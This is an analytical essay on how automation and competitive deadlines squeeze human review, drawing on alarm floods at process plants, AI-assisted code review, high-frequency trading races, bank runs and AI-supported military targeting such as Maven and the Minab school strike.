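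People can also ignore alarms that they have time to read. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Before the explosions, operators had routinely ignored alarms that came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day. At about one every four minutes, these would have taken up only a fifth of one operator's time, so the operators probably ignored them because few were worth reading. During one incident the plant produced 8,500 alarms at about 12 a minute, too fast for any operator to keep up with, but the habit of ignoring alarms had begun at the slower rate.

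### Limits on alarms, and how plants meet them

The main British guide to alarm systems is EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. It uses different scales to rate how often alarms occur in normal running and after a major upset. The guide gave no rating for two bands in the table, 2–5 in normal running and 10–20 after an upset, so Reising and Montgomery labelled them in their study.

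| Alarms in ten minutes | Normal running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2–5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5–10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
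| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; operators will probably abandon the alarm system |

The American standard, ISA-18.2, sets similar limits. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises its target as about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, with no more than ten in any ten minutes. An operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess a problem, act, and see the process respond. The plant should also spend less than 1% of its time in flood, and a flood ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant could meet that target and still have a flood during every serious upset.

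The limit for normal running is much easier to meet. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. About a third of the consoles averaged under one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged between one and two. None stayed under ten alarms in every ten-minute period, and 24 of the 37 had at least one period with more than 100. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it was, because companies had better records for their better consoles. The data are also more than 20 years old, so they don't show how well plants do today.

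To reduce alarms, a plant usually starts with rationalisation. A team of engineers and operators asks what the operator should do when each alarm sounds. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, the alert should not be an alarm. The team sets limits and priorities for the rest, aiming for about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. Because this takes a lot of work, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants whose alarm systems are in reasonable shape start with the "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and needlessly. A team can also replay the past month's alarms to see how many its proposed changes would have removed.

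Fixing the alarms that sound most often lowers the monthly average rate, but that average isn't what matters most in an emergency. A noisy sensor may cause hundreds of alarms a week but hardly any of those that sound when a pump fails.

Controlling alarm floods requires suppression, which means hiding an active alarm according to a rule. Once the high-high temperature alarm sounds, the system can hide the now redundant high alarm. When a pump has stopped, it can hide the low-flow alarm that always follows. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. To prevent chattering, engineers set a gap between the levels at which an alarm sounds and clears, such as 100°C and 98°C.

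Hiding alarms can remove useful evidence. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, reviewed published results and found that alarm reduction had been less successful than expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. In the invented plant, low flow with low pressure at the pump outlet points to a failed pump, while low flow with high pressure points to a blocked pipe. A rule that kept only the low-flow alarm would give the operator one alarm to read instead of two, but they would have to search for the pressure reading to tell the faults apart.

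The number of alarms is therefore an incomplete measure of success. A better test would measure how quickly and how often operators in a simulator find the right fault, with and without the change. The same test would suit AI assistants that group alarms by likely cause, since an assistant can shorten the list and still rank the wrong cause first.

### When a filter chooses what people see

Suppose software filters 10,000 items, of which 10 matter. It flags 90% of the items that matter and 1% of the rest, so a person has to review 9 real cases and about 100 false alarms. At 10 items an hour, this takes about 11 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the full set.

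The filter makes the work possible, but only one in twelve of the items it flags is real. A reviewer who dismissed all of them would be right 92% of the time, so a high rate of correct decisions would not prove that anyone had read them.

The filter rejects the tenth real case, so nobody sees it. Checking 100 rejected items at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The organisation can make the filter less strict, but this may also increase false alarms. If detection rose to 99% and the false alarm rate to 5%, about 509 items would reach the reviewer, who would need 51 hours to read them and would find on average 0.9 more real cases. The extra reading would not be worthwhile for small insurance claims, but it might be for signs of an attack.

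Military writers sometimes describe overload by comparing what people see with everything the sensors collect. One white paper on military AI puts the share of drone data that a commander sees at under 0.01%. Filtering out that much could be dangerous or excellent, depending on whether what remains includes what the commander needs. A drone that films for ten hours at five megabits a second produces about 22 gigabytes. The message "three trucks at the bridge, heading north" takes up about 40 bytes, far less than 0.01% of that, and may be all the commander needs.

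The number of bytes collected depends mostly on the camera. Doubling the resolution in both directions roughly quadruples the raw data, so the share that reaches the commander falls to about a quarter of what it was, even if the commander receives the same message. The useful figures are how many of the things that mattered were reported to someone in time, and how many false reports came with them. Both are harder to obtain, because someone has to go back through the footage and find what the filter missed.

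### Faster code, thinner review

Software companies record every review, so researchers can watch a queue of this kind form. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

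| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a review that includes a human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer grew by a factor of 2.09 and total volume by 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. However, an approval without comment may still have been careful, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

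Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge and 114 at its peak, and the figure was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered sooner because the company also let more changes skip this kind of review. A count of merged pull requests would not have shown the delays or the skipped reviews.

Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the changes than on AI use itself. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that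 when the same developer submitted AI-written and other changes in the same month, both were about equally likely to get a human review.

Thinner review did not produce an obvious drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes declined slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Developers behind AI-written changes were also not disproportionately busy fixing bugs in the following two weeks.

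These results support the fourth step of the argument, in which people stop examining what they approve, but not the fifth, in which errors then spread. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. This case counts against the claim that less human review soon leads to visible failures.

A flat revert rate is still weak evidence that quality held up. Developers revert only the faults they notice, and people who read less code may notice fewer. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take longer than two weeks to cause trouble. He and colleagues also warn that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. Even at a constant revert rate, more changes mean more failures, and reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times. The company could accept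 more failures because developers can usually undo a bad change. Revert rates are a poor guide to the fifth step, which is about actions that people cannot easily undo.

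## How hazards and rivals shorten the time for a decision

The company that set out to double its code output could have picked a lower target or a later date, but a plant operator facing a failed pump or a commander under fire has no such choice. The second step of the argument applies only if there is a deadline that the people in charge can't postpone. Whether machines are bringing such deadlines closer depends on what sets the deadlines.

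### Physical and competitive deadlines

A runaway reaction sets a physical deadline. The reactor in the earlier example warms by 4 degrees a minute regardless of what software the plant uses, so its operator has eight minutes, the same as in 1976. The plant's engineers can lengthen that time by keeping more coolant in reserve, or shorten it by running the reactor hotter.

A competitive deadline arrives when somebody else acts, so unlike a physical deadline, it gets shorter as rivals automate. A trader who spots an out-of-date price can profit from it only until another trader takes the opportunity first. If the other trader buys a faster computer, the first has less time to act, even though the share and the company behind it haven't changed.

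Many deadlines in war depend on both physical limits and a rival's choices. A given missile takes a certain time to cover a given distance, and faster computers at the launch site don't make it land sooner. But the attacker chooses the missile and the launch point, and can leave the defender less time to decide by firing from closer.

CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* recounts another mixed case, from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off, and by the time US radar had located a launcher, it could be miles away. The time the Americans had to strike depended on how quickly the launcher could leave. They eventually met this deadline with armed drones, which could both watch a moving target and fire at it.

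| Event | What ends the time available | Does it come sooner if others automate? |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway reaction | The temperature passes a limit | No |
| Missile in flight | Impact | No, unless the attacker changes the missile or launch point |
| Mobile launcher | The crew drives away | Slightly |
| Out-of-date share price | A rival trades on it | Yes |
| Doubts about a bank | Other depositors empty it | Yes |
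| Newly disclosed software flaw | An attacker uses it | Yes |

### A race with two players

Game theory gives a simple model of a competitive deadline. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 10. Each can have a person review every decision, or go faster by leaving the person out. Going faster costs 4, which covers the equipment and the mistakes a reviewer would have caught. If both move at the same speed, each wins half the time and gets 5 on average, before costs. If one is faster, it takes the whole prize.

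| | B stays slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B stays slow, A gets 6 by going fast and 5 by staying slow. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by staying slow. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both stayed slow. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

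In this race, the prize is V and a side that goes fast loses c by doing so. Going fast is the better choice against a slow rival if V − c > V/2, and against a fast rival if V/2 − c > 0. Both conditions reduce to c < V/2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever c is above zero but less than half the prize. If leaving out the reviewer led to a loss of 6 instead of 4, neither side would do it. An organisation that underestimates the losses from its own mistakes can enter a race it would have done better to stay out of.

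Another assumption in the model is that the faster side takes all 10. Suppose instead that the slower side can recover from being beaten and so keeps 3. Going fast against a slow rival now brings 7 − 4 = 3, which is less than the 5 from staying slow. Against a fast rival, staying slow brings 3 and going fast brings 1, so neither side has a reason to race. Forces that can survive a first attack give an army this kind of protection, and good back-ups give it to the owner of a computer network.

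Finally, the two sides in the model meet once and cannot make a binding agreement. If they meet repeatedly and each responds to the other's haste by going fast too, the side that goes fast first gains one point in that round and loses four in every later one. The prospect of that loss restrains them only if each can see what the other is doing. An inspector can count missile launchers but would find it harder to check whether a launcher waits for a person's approval, since that may be a setting in its software.

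### Millionths of a second

Stock exchanges keep such precise records of the order in which traders act that researchers can measure this kind of race directly. Traders are usually racing to trade at an out-of-date price. For example, contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares trade in Chicago, and a fund that holds the same shares trades in New York. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to act on it makes a nearly certain profit.

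In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found that these opportunities lasted about 97 milliseconds in 2005 and about 7 in 2011, while the profit from each one stayed roughly the same. Competition would normally reduce the profit. But an exchange handles orders one at a time in order of arrival, so somebody is always first, even when every trader sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment. Faster machines change who wins and how much traders must spend to compete, as in the payoff table, but not the profit available. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year, and proposed that exchanges process orders in batches to end the race.

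That study covered a single pair of investments. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured races across a whole market. Ordinary trading records omit failed attempts, so Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. These included orders that arrived too late to trade and attempts to cancel an offer that somebody had already accepted. The paper counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

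The study found an average of 537 races a day between trading firms, or about one a minute, in the shares of each of the 100 largest British companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

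The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues put the overall cost of races at roughly half a basis point, or £5 on a trade of £100,000, and estimated that ending them would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. They estimated the worldwide cost at about $5 billion a year for shares alone, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. This figure is much less certain than the British one because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to every stock market. They also note that electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall than it was when people traded on exchange floors, so the races waste part of that gain.

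These two studies are the best evidence that rivals shorten each other's deadlines, but they are weaker evidence about people deciding in a hurry. By the earlier formula, a person needs about 0.4 seconds to press a key when a single lamp lights up, which is four times the 97 milliseconds available in 2005. People had already left this part of the market, so the fall to 7 milliseconds did not reduce anyone's time to think. They were instead making their decisions when they designed the trading programs, where the deadline depends on how soon a competitor will have a better program.

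### Withdrawing before the others

In the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, depositors raced one another to withdraw their money. On 8 March the bank, which mainly served technology companies, announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise $2.25 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's review, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that day. Washington Mutual's depositors had withdrawn $19 billion over 16 days when it failed in 2008, so money left Silicon Valley Bank more than 30 times as fast.

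In a bank run, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a depositor's best choice can depend on what the others do. Suppose two depositors each have $10 in a bank that can raise only $12 today, by selling assets in a hurry, but can pay each of them $10.50 if both wait. If one withdraws and the other waits, the first gets $10 and the second gets $2. If both withdraw, each gets $6. Each does best by waiting if they expect the other to wait, and by withdrawing if they expect the other to withdraw. Fear of a run can therefore be enough to start one, and a believable guarantee of deposits can stop it.

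But if the bank has hidden losses and can pay depositors who wait only $9 each, withdrawing is better whatever the other depositor does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence from 2023 fits a mixture of the two. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used records of payments between banks to identify runs on 22 banks, only two of which failed (*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*). Banks with weak balance sheets were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks did not. The banks that suffered runs were disproportionately publicly traded, which suggests that depositors took a falling share price or similar public news as a signal to leave. A few large depositors accounted for most of the money withdrawn. The runs lasted two days and then stopped abruptly, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

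Some banks survived by borrowing and by offering depositors higher interest, which gave them more time, as extra coolant would for a reactor. Silicon Valley Bank was badly prepared to borrow because it had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans in 2022 and lacked suitable arrangements for pledging collateral. The Federal Reserve thought that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

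Faster technology only partly explains the run's speed. Rose (2023), in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, points out that large corporations, the main source of withdrawals in earlier runs on the biggest banks, have been able to move money electronically since the late 1970s. Phones and websites made a big difference mostly to households and small businesses. Regulators also blamed social media and the close ties between the bank's depositors, many of whom had the same investors. These depositors may have warned each other faster than depositors did in earlier runs.

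The time available is also much longer when counted from the first sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and from July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. Federal Reserve supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement. By 9 March 2023, anyone at the bank could probably have done little, however fast they worked. The decisions that might have saved it were due months or years earlier, when people had ample time to make them.

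### Attackers and defenders

Announcing a software flaw also starts a race, because attackers and defenders learn of it at the same time. Attackers try to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, before defenders can test a patch and install it on every machine they own.

The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a group of security researchers. The tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first observed exploit. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker's extrapolations put the average at an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

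Grouping flaws by date of disclosure can exaggerate a trend of this kind. If half of all exploited flaws were always attacked after 10 days and the other half after 400, the average for flaws disclosed in 2023 would be 205 days. For flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026, the average as of October would be 10 days, because the slower attacks would not have happened yet. A tracker that did not correct for this would show that attackers had become about twenty times as fast, when their speed had not changed. The effect cannot create attacks within a day where there were none, so the recent figures still suggest that some attackers have become very quick.

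A particular company may be attacked later than the first exploit anywhere in the world, so most owners of a vulnerable machine have longer to act than the average time to first exploit. They cannot know how much longer, so prudent owners plan for the worst.

Once an intruder is inside a network, the defender has to respond before they spread from the first computer to the rest. The reviewer in the earlier example could handle ten cases an hour and received eight. If these cases are security alerts and an intruder needs an hour to spread, the reviewer will finish 14% of them too late. If the reviewer's speed and the number of alerts stay the same but better tools let the intruder spread in half an hour, the share rises to 37%. At ten minutes, it reaches 72%.

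A Cipher Brief article concludes that, against a capable attacker, human review of a patch can guarantee defeat. That depends on how much of the delay comes from the review. If an engineer takes ten minutes to approve a patch and the organisation then takes three days to install it everywhere, skipping the approval saves about 0.2% of the time. Speeding up the installation would help far more. The article's argument is stronger where software can install a fix within seconds and only the approval is slow.

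Defenders can also avoid a race with attackers by finding a flaw first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported in early 2026 that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which experts had missed for decades. If the finder tells only the people who maintain the software, they can prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. But maintainers have to review every reported flaw, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same ones.

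### Deciding faster than the enemy

Armed forces have adopted this kind of race as doctrine. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the AI tools his forces used in the 2026 war against Iran let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He said some processes that had taken hours or days now took seconds. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes a US plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services, also with the goal of a decision cycle faster than the adversary's. It reports that researchers writing in the Chinese army's newspaper expected AI to automate the cycle for autonomous weapons. Each side is planning to be faster than the other, and in the payoff table both end up with 1 when they do this.

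The US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". It adds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system does what its users intend. In the model's terms, this claims that c is small compared with V, but the quoted sentence doesn't measure either.

The sentence also seems to be mainly about how quickly the department adopts AI, which differs from how quickly a commander decides. An army could rush to adopt software that gives its officers more time to think, or spend ten years testing a weapon that fires in milliseconds. A race to adopt AI mostly shortens testing, by months rather than seconds. The two speeds are connected, because an officer with four seconds to decide depends heavily on earlier testing.

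In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how faster weapons would affect deterrence. He considered the greater speed of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves and the loss of human control over them, and stressed how uncertain everyone is about what they can do. This uncertainty makes the race harder to stop, because a government that can't tell whether its rival has automated has to allow for the possibility that the rival will go fast and staying slow will bring nothing, as in the right-hand column of the payoff table. Johnson reports that several scholars expect the apparent advantage of moving first to feed a spiral that undermines deterrence.

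Johnson's own objection is that the doctrine is based on a misreading of John Boyd, whose observe-orient-decide-act cycle it is supposed to follow. For Boyd, orientation shaped the other three steps. It includes a commander's experience and culture, and the picture of the situation formed from new information. A commander who orients badly will observe the wrong things and decide quickly on the wrong action. Boyd also wrote that the fast rhythm of lower levels "must work within the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels". A pilot may have to choose in a second, but a government deciding whether to seek peace has more time and gains little from matching that pace.

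Johnson argues that using fast machines only at the lower level would not confine their effects to that level, because a single strike can change the course of a war. He wrote in 2022 about systems that did well only at narrow tasks, so his list of things machines cannot do would need fresh evidence today. His point about levels does not depend on that list, because even a perfect machine for choosing targets would not settle how many targets a government should want to hit, or how soon.

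Other critics say that armies choose much of their tempo. In the CNA commentary, the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella describe the US military as "privileging speed over deliberation" and trace its efforts to shorten the targeting cycle back to the Second World War, when the cycle could take weeks or months. They are right about many targets. A bridge will still be there tomorrow, and a government that opens a war usually picks the day. But the crew of a ship under missile attack can't choose when to respond, and a launcher that is about to drive away has to be hit before it leaves. The same headquarters may face all of these situations in one afternoon, so it can end up applying a rule suited to defending the ship when it decides whether to strike the bridge.

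One side's choices can also shorten the time the other side has to decide. If an attacker strikes 500 targets on the first day instead of 50, the defender has to respond at that pace whether or not the attacker needed to hurry.

### Whether faster analysis leaves time to think

Defenders of automation have a good reply to all this. If software does the sorting in seconds, people can spend the time it saves on judgement. Whether they do can be worked out from three numbers:

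time for judgement per decision = staff time / number of decisions − preparation time per decision.

Suppose a team works 480 minutes a day and spends 50 minutes gathering the facts for each of eight proposed actions. That leaves 10 minutes to judge each one. Software then cuts the fact-gathering to 5 minutes per action.

| Decisions a day | Preparation for each | Left for judging each |
|---|---|---|
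| 8, without the software | 50 min | 10 min |
| 8, with the software | 5 min | 55 min |
| 32 | 5 min | 10 min |
| 60 | 5 min | 3 min |
| 96 | 5 min | None |

With the software, people have more than five times as long to think about each decision if the number of decisions stays the same. If the number quadruples, the gain disappears, and if it rises further, they have less time than before they had the software. Cutting three-quarters of the staff has the same effect as quadrupling the decisions. A faster pace also removes the gain. If the commander wants an answer within 15 minutes of the first report, people have at most 10 minutes to think about each decision, however many of them are free.

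The limited evidence suggests that organisations often use the time AI saves for purposes other than human judgement. CNA cites a 2024 investigation by Georgetown University into the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to help reduce an intelligence-processing team from 2,000 people to 20. For the same amount of work, that is one hundredth of the human hours. Most of the hours cut were probably spent on sorting, so the remaining 20 people may have as long to judge each case as anyone had before, but they did not gain the hours that the software saved. The software company in the previous section used AI to double its output, but its reviewers wrote no more comments than before.

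In *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026) conclude from 388 academic, military and institutional documents that people are moving from deliberating to approving options a machine has produced. They studied themes in the documents, so their findings show that this concern is widespread but do not measure how much time anyone has lost.

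Both benefits in Cooper's phrase about smarter and faster decisions come from the same saved time. A commander who gets the facts an hour sooner can think for an extra hour, act an hour earlier, or divide the hour between the two. According to the payoff table, a commander facing a rival will use most of the hour to act earlier, unless the slower side can survive losing the first round. But an operator whose software diagnoses a failed pump in one second can keep nearly all of the three minutes saved for thinking, provided the plant doesn't give them more reactors to watch, because a quicker diagnosis doesn't make the pump fail more often or the reactor heat up faster.

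## Approving military targets prepared by software

Like the program that diagnoses a failed pump, software that prepares targets for an attack saves time by supplying the facts sooner, and a person still has to approve the action. A plant operator can check the diagnosis against the temperature, but a commander approving a strike on a distant building usually has to trust records that other people compiled, sometimes years earlier.

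### From sensor to strike

Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that in the United States, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally handled different parts of it. Much of their work now runs through the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cites a Financial Times report that more than 20,000 people in 35 military organisations were using Maven by May 2025. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications.

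| Stage | What people do | What Maven adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gather images, radar data and intercepted signals | Combines more than 150 data inputs |
| Identify | Work out what an object or building is | Classifies possible targets |
| Nominate | Propose targets that serve the operation's aims | Ranks them by importance |
| Match a weapon | Choose how to attack | Recommends a weapon |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Judge whether the strike is lawful and whom it could hurt | Drafts a legal justification |
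| Approve | Accept or reject the target | Presents the assembled case |
| Strike | Launch the weapon | Helps commanders coordinate |
| Assess | Find out what the strike did | Helps evaluate the result |

Maven saves time mainly before the legal review. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against the operation's aims. Before the 2026 attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times.

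When software speeds up the preparation of a target, the pressure to shorten human review and approval increases. Suppose planners spend five hours identifying a target, nominating it and choosing a weapon, then half an hour on review and ten minutes on approval. Review and approval take up 12% of the total, so a commander in a hurry would gain little by skipping them. If software cuts the five hours to five minutes, review and approval still take 40 minutes, but that is now 89% of the total. Anyone who wants to save more time then has to cut the human checks.

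How closely people need to check the software's work depends partly on how often it is wrong. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may well have improved since then. A system's estimate of its own accuracy can also mislead reviewers. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence.

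### What the savings measure

The best-known estimate of the labor Maven saves comes from the Georgetown University study, which found that about 20 people could do the work of more than 2,000. The study compared people using Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps with a targeting staff from about twenty years earlier, in the Iraq war that began in 2003, though commentators often describe the figure as a cut in one team. The corps had developed its methods largely in exercises, and sensors, networks and weapons had all changed since 2003.

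The study compared how much targeting work each group could complete, but not how many of the targets were correct, how many civilians the strikes would have killed or how long anyone spent checking. The corps was aiming for 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The US Air Force looked more directly at the quality of options in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, worked through simulated problems with and without software that proposed courses of action. According to the Air Force, the software produced options up to 90% faster. Evaluators judged 97% of the best system's options to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced without it.

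This is evidence that faster planning need not be worse. If a team needs 20 minutes to work out an option, cutting that time by 90% frees 18 minutes to think about it. However, the test favours the software, because it compares the best system with people in general. The Air Force also ran the experiments and announced the results. After an earlier round, a US Space Force general said that the software produced many options quickly, but that they were not always viable.

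The experiments tested whether a plan was tactically valid, meaning that it would work with the forces available, not whether the target was what the records described. If a database wrongly lists a school as a naval headquarters, a plan to destroy it with two cruise missiles could still be tactically valid. Even if 97% of options were valid, a batch of 1,000 would contain about 30 bad ones for a reviewer to find.

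### Twenty seconds for each name

The most widely quoted claim about hurried checks is that Israeli officers in the war in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on a name marked by the Lavender system before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The claim comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

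The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that attacking it was lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the army's records.

The total review time at each rate would be:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

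37,000 × 1 hour = 37,000 hours.

Fifty officers sharing the work could each finish in about four hours at 20 seconds a name. At an hour a name, each would need 740 hours, or more than four months of 40-hour weeks. An army that wanted a long list within days would therefore need very short checks or a very large staff.

According to the same six officers, the army had checked a sample and knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. An officer can learn in 20 seconds whether a voice on a recording is male, but that check would rarely reveal that a man shares a militant's name or now uses a militant's old phone number. If the officers' account is right, their approval was nominal, because their check could not find the most likely errors.

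The officers also said that their superiors pressed them to produce more targets, and that the army often attacked suspects at home, where a person may return every night. Some opportunities to strike would have been brief, but attacking people at home did not require the army to check each identity in 20 seconds. It could have spent an hour on each person and attacked fewer people each week.

### The school in Minab

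On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At about 10:45 that morning, roughly an hour into the attack according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a school day (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) gives two other counts. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, and Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

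The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Some described the internal investigation to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times carried, and others spoke to CNN. Their accounts are fairly consistent, but nobody outside the government can check them against the investigation's report.

The error began with an old record. In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the building and the base, and a separate entrance. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

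A US analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database, which supplies information for choosing targets, continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The analyst's note never reached the commanders, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of a July 2026 CNN report.

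In the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalise targets.

Antena 3 reports that analysts hurried to update thousands of target records before the bombing began. They started with mobile targets and those most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They did not get to many fixed sites, so some records on the strike list were more than ten years old.

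The databases contained warnings that these records needed checking, and a senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the target list. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". One source said that the Pentagon was pushing everyone to move faster and that the leaders of Central Command, which conducted the attack, had not resisted.

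Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though why they expected this is unclear. They seem to have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. They may have assumed that Maven had done a check it was not designed to do.

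Central Command had also lost most of the specialists who might have questioned the target. The Biden administration had built up teams to prevent civilian harm after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90% across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News.

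None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their reviews, which included mapping the civilian surroundings and looking for less risky ways to strike, had become routine but were not compulsory. Officials told Bloomberg that the command had also decided not to involve the team in planning. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

### What human approval could establish

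Admiral Cooper said in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions about what to strike and when. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to expect more of them than the contracts specify.

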